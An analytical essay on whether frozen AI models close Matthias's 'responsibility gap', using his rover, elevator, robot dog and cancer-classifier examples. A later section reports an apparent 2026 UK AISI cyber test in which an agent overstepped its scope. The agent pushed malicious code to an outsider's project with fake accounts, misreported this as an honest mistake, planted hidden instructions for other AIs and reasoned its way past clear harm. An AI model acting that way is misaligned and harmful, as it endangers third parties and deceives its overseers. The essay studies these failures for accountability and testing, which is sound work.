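# Frozen AI models, online learners and the responsibility gap argument

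## The 2004 argument and what it says about learning

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible for it. The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. The paper has become a common starting point for arguments about who is responsible for what autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and chatbots do.

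Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning after they are put into use. Most of today's large AI models do not. A company trains a model and releases it, and the numbers inside it stay fixed until the company issues a new version. This might give the company back control, and responsibility with it, depending on which part of Matthias's argument his conclusion rests on and what people attach to the model after its release.

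In this report, the developer is whoever trains and releases the model, the role Matthias gave to the "manufacturer" or "programmer". The operator is whoever puts the system to work, such as a hospital, a firm, or a private person running an AI agent (a system that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions).

### The argument step by step

Matthias began with what it means to hold a person responsible. On the account he adopted, it means either expecting her to explain what she intended and believed, or treating her as a proper target of reactions such as resentment, censure and praise. Neither is fair unless she had control over what she did. Control requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose one action from a suitable range. The rest of the argument depends on this control condition.

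An operator's control over an ordinary machine depends on the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do in normal use. The operator can plan around that behavior, so he is responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as specified. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. The manual can also be an unwritten, shared understanding of how something works, as in Matthias's example of a candle. Someone who burns his house down with a candle that worked normally has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects candles to explode.

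Laid out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and had a real choice of actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from manufacturer to operator by specifying what the machine will do.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it meets in use, so no manual can specify that behaviour in advance.
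4. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict or prevent a particular harmful act, and neither can the operator.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that act.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs with fixed rules cannot do the work.
7. So there is a growing class of harms for which nobody is fairly responsible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, restate the conclusion as a dilemma in which we must give up either learning machines or responsibility. They also point out that the responsibility at stake is culpability, or fair blame for a wrong. Paying for the damage is a separate matter. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains that under strict liability, someone who runs a dangerous activity for her own purposes bears the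 loss if the danger materializes, even if she did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but a legal rule can make somebody pay without closing the gap he described.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "could not predict this act" to "is not to blame for it". Matthias thought a developer must know a great deal to be held responsible. In a footnote he considered statistical knowledge, for instance that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, and dismissed it because such a figure is no guarantee against errors. That seems too strict. A carmaker that knows one brake in a thousand will fail cannot say which car will crash, but hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse.

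English negligence law has a looser standard of knowledge, because a claimant need not show that the exact mechanism of harm was foreseeable. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a hypothetical household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant, for reasons nobody can establish. The makers could argue that they had no way to foresee the injury, but the claimant need only show that harm of this kind is a foreseeable risk of letting a robot loose around an infant, even if the risk is tiny. The makers might still escape liability if they took every reasonable precaution, and then nobody would be liable. So the responsibility gap can remain under this standard, but the dispute shifts from whether the developer could predict the act to whether it took enough care over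 a type of risk it knew about.

Some philosophers are content with that result. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this comes close to begging the question, since nobody has yet worked out whether engineers can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer who failed to advertise a machine's dangers properly might be responsible for selling it, though not for the particular thing it later did.

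### Three ways to lose control

In Matthias's definition of machine learning, the rules a machine acts on "can be changed during the operation of the machine, by the machine itself". But he attributed the loss of control to three separate causes without distinguishing them.

One problem Matthias identified is that developers cannot read what a neural network has learned. In the older style of AI program, which he called symbolic, knowledge is stored as explicit facts and rules that a programmer can look up and correct. A neural network's knowledge is spread across its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. Nobody can tell from looking at the weights what the network has learned or, more worryingly, what it has missed, so the developer can only give it test inputs and check the outputs. Matthias saw a further layer of obscurity in genetic programming,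 where a process modelled on evolution writes the program instead of the human designer.

The rules also change during operation. Matthias's main example of a learning method was reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts itself according to how well they worked. He wrote that it "lifts the distinction between the training and application phases". The system explores while doing its job, so it has to make mistakes, and its creator has to permit them. As the creator's influence shrinks, the machine is shaped more by whoever uses it and whatever situations it meets.

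A software agent or a space vehicle acts where its maker cannot see it, and the maker may learn of a fault only much later. Other machines handle too many variables too quickly for anyone to follow, or have information that the operator lacks. Matthias added that a human supervisor would sometimes cost too much.

Only the changing rules require the machine to keep learning while in use. With learning switched off, its weights are just as unreadable, and it is just as fast and as far away. Matthias's own examples support this. He explained that people find out what a neural network knows by testing it "after the training of the network is finished", so he was describing a network that no longer learns. Before introducing any learning machine, he also described a technician on Earth who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and concluded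 that nobody was responsible.

Learning in use makes the other problems much more serious. If nobody can read the weights, testing is the only way left to find out how the machine behaves. But a network that keeps learning does not stay the same after the test, and Matthias concluded that people cannot fully check it even indirectly. So the strongest version of his case does depend on learning after release. If the model stays fixed, the developer's test results still apply to the machine in use.

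The value of that depends on how much tests can cover. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argue that unpredictability is also intrinsic to "frozen" systems, for two main reasons. The training data may contain few examples of some kinds of situation, and the outputs in those situations can be more or less anything. Or the system may fit its examples too closely, so that it does well on them and badly on cases that fall in between. In either case, a small change in the input can abruptly change the output. Tests only sample the possible inputs, which are practically endless for a system that takes in ordinary language or camera images. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think lawyers should worry more about this unpredictability than about learning in use, since they expect safety regulators to forbid learning in use wherever it could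 make a product physically dangerous.

Readers of Matthias disagree about whether a machine's ability to learn is the main cause of the gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him as saying it is, and object that this is too narrow because opaque systems and large organisations can produce gaps without any learning. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also traces his gap to systems that adjust their own neural networks to fit their context, and treats their opacity as an extra difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) instead restates the problem for today's AI agents as a lack of control and foresight, with no role for learning in use. If learning is the main cause, freezing the weights should close most of the gap, but if it is one cause among several, the others remain. Matthias's definition favours the first reading, though half of what he described does not require learning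 in use.

### How developers train a model and how it can change afterwards

Training sets a model's weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. When someone later uses the model, it applies what it learned in training to a new input, ordinarily without changing its weights. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use. An online learner, the kind of machine Matthias had in mind, changes its own weights or rules from experience while it is in use.

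The everyday word "learning" covers changes both before and after a system's release, but a system can learn a great deal before release and nothing after it. The Law Commission defines adaptiveness as the ability to learn and so to change one's outputs over time. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go, but the improvement the Commission describes came from games that AlphaGo played in training.

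A frozen model can still be changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, such as a large set of medical scans. Developers can fine-tune their own models, including to update ones they have already released. Who else can do it depends partly on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change or withdraw it. Open weights are weights that the developer has published for download, and it cannot recall the downloaded copies.

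A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Its context is everything it receives when it answers, including the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. If a user tells a frozen model to answer in French, it may do so for the rest of the conversation, but the effect ends once that instruction is no longer in the context. Memory here means a store outside the weights that the system writes to during use and reads from later. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, use persistence to distinguish learning in use from thinking for longer about one question. Thinking for longer leaves the model unchanged afterwards, whereas a system that learns in use stores something that affects what it does next time.

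A formula makes the distinction easier to see. Write the output at time t as

yₜ ~ f(Wₜ, Mₜ, xₜ)

where W stands for the weights, M for the memory and x for the rest of the input. The sign ~ means that the system draws the output from a range of possible ones, so the same W, M and x can give different answers on different occasions. Three kinds of system then differ in what carries the subscript t, which marks the things that vary with time:

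- Frozen model: yₜ ~ f(W, xₜ). Only the input changes.
- Online learner: yₜ ~ f(Wₜ, xₜ). The input changes, and experience changes the weights.
- Frozen model with memory: yₜ ~ f(W, Mₜ, xₜ). The input changes, and experience changes the memory, while the weights stay put.

This simplifies a formula from *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which memory also affects behaviour through what the system retrieves and not through updates to the weights. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) has a close equivalent that separates the whole store from the part the system retrieves at a given moment. This separation matters in practice because a bad entry can stay in the store for months without effect until a question causes the system to retrieve it.

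Continual learning is any method by which a system keeps improving from experience after release, whether by updating its weights or a store of information outside them. Some language models learn online in the strict sense, mainly in research. Hou and colleagues describe a method in which a model answers the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and updates its own weights accordingly, without being given the right answer. But *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports that the weights of the agents firms run are fixed at deployment and updated rarely, if ever. Retraining costs money, can erase earlier skills, and requires new safety checks. Matthias's prediction that practically useful technologies would have to learn during operation turned out to be wrong, at least for the weights of large models.

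He may have been closer to right about the whole system. Tablan and colleagues gave a frozen model a memory and set it 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank, four times each. After every attempt the agent was told whether it had succeeded, and in one version of the experiment it also received the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. It then wrote itself a rule for next time. When told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large reached a success rate 1.6 times that of the same model without memory. With corrections the rate rose to 2.6 times, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved. The versions without memory did not improve from one round to the next.

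There are reasons to discount the size of these gains. The three researchers work for a company that makes the memory system, the feedback was always accurate, and the agent met the same tasks again, so some of the improvement is just remembering an answer. Even so, the agent's behaviour changed substantially from experience while the weights stayed the same, which is what matters here.

The agent wrote its notes in the form "when this happens, do that", and no human edited them. The machine was changing its rules during its own operation, which is almost word for word what Matthias meant by machine learning. In his account, a symbolic program learns by adding new facts and rules to its database. He thought this kind of program the least troubling, because people can inspect the database and correct it. This is partly true of memory today. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes external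 stores as explicit and open to inspection and updating, and knowledge held inside the model as harder to inspect and edit. But reading a note in the store doesn't tell someone what the model will do with it, because the weights that turn the note into an action are unreadable.

Testing has a related problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark reports and safety reviews a model collects after release all refer to one specific set of weights, so a retrained model loses its certification. A frozen model with a memory keeps its weights and so, formally, its certification. But the testers examined the system with an empty memory, or with whatever the memory held that day, and the system the operator is running may behave quite differently.

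### Four questions for the cases

Whether a model was frozen or learning is therefore too coarse a question to settle who had control. Four narrower questions work better, and each concerns the control condition, meaning what a person could have known or done.

1. What changes after release? It may be the weights, a memory, the instructions, or nothing except the inputs.
2. Who or what changes it? A developer who decides to retrain a model has made a choice that others can hold against it. That is harder to say of a developer whose published weights a stranger has retrained, or when the software rewrites its own notes.
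3. What could testing have revealed beforehand? If the behaviour was there to find on the day of release, the developer had a chance to know about it, and the argument is then over how hard it should have looked.
4. Who can inspect the system, stop it, or reverse the change? Someone who could not have predicted a harm may still have been able to cut it short, and from the moment she learns of it she has both the knowledge and the choice that Matthias required.

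## The four machines in the original paper

Matthias illustrated his argument with a Mars rover, an elevator, a lung-cancer classifier and a robot dog. He then described them all as machines whose rules can change while they operate. This is true of the elevator. He imagined versions of the rover and the dog that could learn more than the real machines did. Nothing he wrote about the cancer classifier suggests that it kept learning once a clinic had it.

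### The rover

NASA's Pathfinder rover could steer around obstacles by itself. Matthias imagines a similar vehicle that also learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how easy the crossing was. When a similar image comes up later, the rover uses the stored estimate to decide whether to drive on or go around, but one day it falls into a hole.

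The operator gave no command that sent the rover there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound, that the code was correct, and that the rover acted on facts it had gathered on Mars, which were never part of his program.

The rover learns by adding records to a store, which is also how the frozen banking agent that Tablan and colleagues tested improved. Matthias's description doesn't require the rover to have a neural network. He calls the store a "database", the word he also uses for symbolic programs, so by his own account people could inspect and correct it. Engineers on Earth could have the rover send its records home and check for bad ones. That would be slow, and a rover that waited for approval of every record would lose much of the benefit of steering itself, but the mission's planners would make that trade knowingly.

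The programmer's defence also has a flaw. Matthias has him assume that similar terrain will produce similar images. Even if it does, the rover's method works only if similar images also mean similar terrain, and a crust of dust over a pit may look exactly like the solid ground next to it. The programmer decided before launch that the rover would judge terrain by its appearance, and he could have tested this on Earth with a covered pit. He could therefore have known about the weakness, but he could not have predicted the accident, because he had no way of knowing which records the rover would collect or where the pit was.

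### The elevator

Adaptive elevators were already in regular use when Matthias wrote, and he cites products from Otis and Schindler. *An Adaptive Elevator Group Control System Using Neural Networks* (Markon, Kita and Nishikawa, 1994, in Japanese) describes how to build one by training a network to imitate an existing controller, then letting it adjust itself by reinforcement learning during operation. The elevator maker Fujitec (2021) advertises a system that learns control rules to suit the traffic in each building.

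In Matthias's story, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer says that the elevator had changed its own parameters to suit the building, so nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be able to prove mathematically that the system will eventually reach the lowest overall waiting time, but it will still make errors along the way.

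An invented example with small numbers makes it easier to see what the manufacturer can know. Suppose a controller has to choose where an empty car should wait. For each floor it keeps a value, which is its estimate of the minutes passengers will wait if the car idles there, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. The ground floor starts at −1 and floor 34 at −2, so the car idles at the ground. After each idle period the controller updates the value of the floor it used:

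new V = V + 0.2(r − V)

V is the old value and r is the result the controller got. The 0.2 means each update moves the value a fifth of the way from V to r.

Now a week-long conference opens on floor 34, which is Matthias's example of changing traffic. Whenever the elevator idles at the ground floor, people upstairs wait three minutes, so r = −3.

| Idle period | Calculation | Ground floor | Floor 34 | Where the car waits next |
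|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 0.2(−3 + 1) | −1.40 | −2 | Ground floor |
| 2 | −1.40 + 0.2(−3 + 1.40) | −1.72 | −2 | Ground floor |
| 3 | −1.72 + 0.2(−3 + 1.72) | −1.98 | −2 | Ground floor |
| 4 | −1.98 + 0.2(−3 + 1.98) | −2.18 | −2 | Floor 34 |

The controller switches after the fourth bad period. Those four periods are the kind of mistake that Matthias thought unavoidable. A frozen controller with the same starting values never switches. If the week has 100 idle periods, and each one spent on floor 34 causes one minute of waiting, the learner causes 108 minutes in total (four periods at three minutes and 96 at one) and the frozen controller causes 300.

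Freezing makes this elevator worse at its job but lets the manufacturer know more about how it will behave. A technician who simulates a busy upper floor before installation will see the car return to the ground every time, and that result holds for every frozen copy in every building. A test of the learner holds only for the history the tester gave it. When the conference ends, the learner will keep sending the car to floor 34 for about four more bad periods while people queue in the lobby. A tester would have missed this on the day of installation unless he had simulated the end of a conference as well as the start.

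The learner in this example is still entirely predictable to anyone who knows the traffic, because its updating rule never changes. The manufacturer doesn't know when passengers will arrive, and Markon and colleagues describe these arrivals as random and unpredictable. A real controller with a neural network would be much harder to follow by hand, but its maker could run the same kind of simulation. Somebody in the building probably knew about the conference weeks ahead. Matthias discusses only the manufacturer here, not the building's manager, who could have told the elevator company or switched the cars to a different mode.

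Learning may also have had little to do with the executive's half-hour wait. A controller designed to minimize overall waiting time can leave one person stranded if doing so saves other people enough time, even if it has finished learning or never learned at all. The manufacturer chose that goal. It could also have added a fixed rule, which learning could not change, that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes.

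### The robot dog

Sony began selling AIBO, a robot dog, in 1999. Matthias reports that it could learn words and new movements, though he concedes in a footnote that some of the experiments needed modified robots that were not on sale. He then imagines an advanced version that changes its walking style over time to improve its performance. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, and exactly why.

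The AIBO sold to consumers got its walk differently. In *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits with Two Quadruped Robots* (2005), Hornby, Takamura and colleagues describe how they developed it at Sony. Each gait was a list of numbers that a program turned into leg movements. The robot started with 30 random gaits and tried them on a carpet in a walled pen, using its own sensors to measure how fast and how straight it went. A procedure modelled on evolution combined and altered the better gaits and discarded the worse ones. Sony's quality assurance department approved one of the resulting gaits, and the company put it in the first consumer model, which sold more than 10,000 units.

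This robot dog learned to walk in a laboratory, and its gait was already a finished set of numbers when it reached people's homes. The researchers thought a robot that kept evolving its behaviour in the real world might be valuable, but they left that for future work.

Hornby and colleagues noticed, however, that the same fixed set of numbers often performed quite differently on another robot of the same type, or on another surface. To deal with this, they made the training harder by laying plastic rods across the carpet, so that robots with low steps caught their feet and fell over. In tests on three robots, the best gait from the obstructed carpet was faster than the best from the plain carpet on all four surfaces they tried. A further round of this training produced the gait Sony shipped, which moved the robot at nine metres a minute.

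If a shop-bought AIBO had hurt a child by walking into him, Sony could hardly have claimed that it had not foreseen the robot walking. It could make that claim, up to a point, about the galloping of Matthias's imaginary dog, since perhaps nobody at the company would have thought of it. But the company would have given the robot the aim of improving its performance, let it choose its own speed, and sold it to families with small children. It could have set a top speed that the learning could not change. Even if nobody foresaw the gallop, these choices seem a decent answer to the question "Why exactly?"

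### The cancer classifier

The lung-cancer system comes from a 2002 paper by Zhou, Jiang, Yang and Chen. It learns to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. Matthias says that such systems are meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. The system is an ensemble, which combines the results of several neural networks that classify the same image.

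The designers made the system report cancer when in doubt, so it rarely tells a sick patient that she is healthy but more often tells a healthy patient that she is sick. Matthias notes that a false alarm does not immediately threaten anyone's life but can cause serious financial, practical and emotional harm. He concludes that the programmer did the best he could and isn't responsible for the false alarms, provided everyone clearly knew the system's limitations beforehand.

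Learning in use plays no part in the rural clinic case. It would also have been difficult to arrange, because a network that learns from labelled examples needs someone to supply the right answers, and the point of the case is that nobody at the clinic can. On the most natural reading, then, the original paper already included a frozen model, and Matthias thought that this model left a responsibility gap too.

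But Matthias excuses the programmer because the machine's faults were known in advance, whereas he excused the elevator company because it could not have known what its machine would do. He writes that the programmer "correctly decided" to shift the errors towards false alarms. The programmer knew the relevant facts and chose between the available options, so he meets Matthias's own condition for control. He can also explain fully what he intended and believed.

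Another invented example shows how much he knows. Suppose a frozen classifier gives a false alarm for 3% of healthy patients, and a clinic uses it on 900 healthy people. The expected number of false alarms is 900 × 0.03 = 27, and the actual number will usually fall between about 17 and 37. Nobody can say in advance which patients will get them. The classifier would give the same wrong answer to the same image every time, so in a sense each error could have been found on the day of release, but only by someone who already had that patient's slide and knew she was healthy.

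If we add 100 patients who do have cancer and the classifier catches 99 of them, it reports cancer in 126 people altogether, and 27 of those reports, or about 21%, are wrong. The clinic can then tell each of the 126 that there is roughly a one in five chance of a mistake, and it can get a second opinion before anybody operates.

Matthias considered having a human expert check the machine's diagnoses but rejected the idea, arguing that a clinic with an expert would not need the machine. That is true if the expert has to look at every slide, but much less convincing if the clinic can send 126 slides out of 1,000 to a pathologist in the nearest city. Where even that is impossible, the clinic has to choose between an imperfect test and no test, and Matthias says that society chooses the imperfect test because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Even then, whoever decides to install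 the machine there can look up its error rate first.

### Is knowing the error rate enough?

Matthias thought not, because a statistic cannot guarantee that no errors will occur. If he is right, freezing a model does not close the responsibility gap. The developer of the frozen classifier expects about 27 false alarms but will never know which people they concern. More testing would only make that estimate more precise.

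This standard excuses too much, just as it would excuse the carmaker that knows some of its brakes will fail. Suppose a second programmer carelessly sets the threshold so that 30% of healthy patients get a false alarm, when 3% was easily achievable. He can expect 270 false alarms among the 900. He can't name those patients either, so by Matthias's standard he is no more responsible for them than the careful programmer is for his 27. Yet we would blame him for the extra suffering even though he couldn't have said who would suffer. Vaccine makers and surgeons also often know roughly how many people a treatment will harm but not which ones. If that ignorance removed responsibility, the responsibility gap would have existed long before learning machines.

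One consideration still supports Matthias's side. A healthy woman who spends a month believing she has lung cancer may want to know why this happened to her, and nobody can tell her. The careful programmer knew that somebody would end up in her place, and he accepted this in order to miss fewer cancers. He did not single her out or treat her with contempt, which is what people usually resent, but he owes her an explanation of the tradeoff. If the explanation is good, nobody deserves blame for the harm she suffered. This differs from a responsibility gap because someone had the knowledge and the control and used them well.

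Other critics try to remove the gap without relying on knowledge. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, point out that the law often holds people responsible for harm they did not control. Parents can be liable for what their children do and factory owners for damage their workers cause, and the producer who takes the profit can reasonably bear the losses. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the field into fatalists such as Matthias, who think the gap cannot be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Marino and Tamburrini sound closer to the deflationists, but they accept that their solution moves from moral responsibility to liability, so it leaves Matthias's question about blame open.

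Marino and Tamburrini are more helpful on how far an error rate can be relied on. Their main example is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a branch of learning theory that studies when a system can learn a rule so that, with high probability, its error is small. They observe that even when such a guarantee is available, the rare errors may still be disastrous. In practice, developers usually have only test results, which are good evidence only if the test cases resemble later cases.

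Suppose the 3% comes from a test in which 30 of 1,000 healthy patients got a false alarm. Ordinary statistics would put the true rate between about 2% and 4%, but only for patients and slides like those in the test. If the rural clinic uses a different stain, the rate there could be 3% or 20%, and the developer who never checked would not know which. He would have to answer for not checking, or for selling to a clinic whose slides he had never seen.

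Freezing a model at least keeps the developer's error rate accurate as long as the patients and slides stay similar. If knowing that rate is enough for responsibility, which seems right, Matthias's argument is much weaker against frozen systems whose error rate someone has measured.

The classifier's errors are fairly easy to count, because it can go wrong in only two ways and doctors understand how bad each one is. A model that can write any text or take actions on a computer can go wrong in ways nobody has listed, and its developer may have no error rate for the kind of harm that eventually happens.

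## A frozen model that surprised its developer: the UK test of July 2026

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model that can take actions on a computer as well as write text. Its weights are fixed, and Anthropic makes changes by releasing new versions such as Mythos 5.1. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model attacked the project of a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

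Fixed weights might let a developer test a model before release and expect the results to hold, rerun the same model after an accident to find out what went wrong, and correct the fault in the next version. The July case is good evidence that rerunning the model is useful. It is weaker evidence that test results hold after release, and Anthropic and AISI still disagree about the correction.

### What happened in the test

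The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, a model went beyond its permitted scope on the real internet, for a total of 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

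AISI deliberately made the test conditions permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was on, as was then normal in AISI's cyber tests, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had not told the models to stay off the internet.

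In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and chose a project there without properly checking that it was connected to the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. An outside developer spotted the problem and warned people. The model called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it, and tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the run stopped only when the model reached its text limit.

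UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic still judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

As the operator, AISI had considerable control. It chose to connect the model to the internet and to leave out safeguards. Some of its instructions were also faulty, because they prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 targeted the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is building real-time monitoring. These precautions were available in July, so AISI is responsible for exposing strangers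 to the risk. It is harder to say what Anthropic should have known.

### Did the agent remember anything?

Mythos 5 was acting on notes only from the run it was in. The case would look more like Matthias's rover if those notes had come from many earlier runs. A model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls this compaction. Mythos 5's summary listed what it had found, the accounts it had created and its next steps. The paper describes no store of notes that passed from one run to another.

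The agent wrote the summary and read it later, so it had a memory in the strict sense, though a short-lived one. The notes could have misled the agent, because they used the word "personas" for the people it was attacking, which suggests invented characters, and it reread that label each time it resumed work. When the researchers replaced the word with "people" and let the model continue, it kept attacking.

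That makes the label an unlikely cause, but the summary may still have contributed. The edited version still contained a half-finished attack and a plan to continue it. A model may be more willing to continue an attack than to start one, and XenoSpectrum reports that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

### Running the attack again

In August AISI did not know whether or when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. By October AISI had a partial answer, because it could put the same model back in the same situation.

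Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated realistic replies to everything the model tried. Separately, they asked the model about the situation, including whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

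The edits were 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers ran 25 trials per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Once about four clarifications had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials.

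The model's answers showed that it could draw the right conclusion from the summary, but it didn't act on that conclusion, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain its behavior. Most of the other models had a smaller gap between their answers and their actions, and for some of them it nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared, and they found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue.

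One of the bad arguments is probably related to freezing. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the year really was 2026. A frozen model's knowledge of the world stops when its training does, so it can mistake a real date for an invented one.

This kind of investigation can use any copy of a frozen model, but for an online learner it requires a saved copy of the weights as they were at the time of the accident. Matthias's elevator company could have saved its controller's settings every night, though it would have had to plan for that.

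The replays have limits. They took place in a simulation, and they show when Mythos 5 attacks much more clearly than why, since the model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but they didn't have the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

The timing of these results also matters for Matthias's argument. Nobody could have used them to prevent the July attack, but anyone who has given Mythos 5 a long task with open internet access since October has had fair warning.

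### Could Anthropic have known before release?

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before releasing it and described the tests in a document called the system card. There, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 also got the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, in which a stranger tries to hijack a model by hiding instructions in what it reads. In July, however, Mythos 5 itself tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems, without anyone having hijacked it.

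AISI later built a test for the July behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues describe 100 simulated hacking challenges that each start with a summary of many failed attempts. The test records whether the model gives up on the permitted target and tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also records the main reason models gave for not going through with it.

| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
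|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

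Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had very different results on this task. The real difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, anyone who relied on the two models behaving alike on this kind of task would have been badly wrong.

The behaviour was not hard to find with the right test. If a model shows a behaviour in 60% of runs, there is about a 99% chance of seeing it at least once in five runs (1 − 0.4⁵). The test needs no internet connection and puts no outsider at risk. Anthropic could have run a similar one before June if it had thought to.

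Anthropic had some reason to think of this kind of failure, though it did not yet know it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, among transcripts that an earlier search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Those cases were more excusable than the one in July, because the instructions wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic had held a record of a similar failure for about five months before it released Mythos 5.

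This resembles the question an English court would ask about the household robot in a negligence case. The developer could hardly have predicted an attack on this particular maintainer, but it could have found out that the model was prone to such attacks. The argument is over whether it should have checked.

With each new model, it gets harder for a developer to claim that this type of harm was unforeseeable. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a test before the model's public release, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The 32% is less clear evidence than it looks, because GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Still, nobody who releases a model after a result like that can claim the harm was unforeseeable.

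### Why fixed weights do not fix behaviour

With the weights fixed, a model's inputs still vary, and so can its answers to the same input.

There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. If each word in a 100-word request had just one plausible alternative, the request would have 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, and Opus 4.8 can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of these differences don't matter, because similar requests usually get similar answers. Testers therefore need to cover the kinds of situation that matter rather than every wording, but they can easily miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

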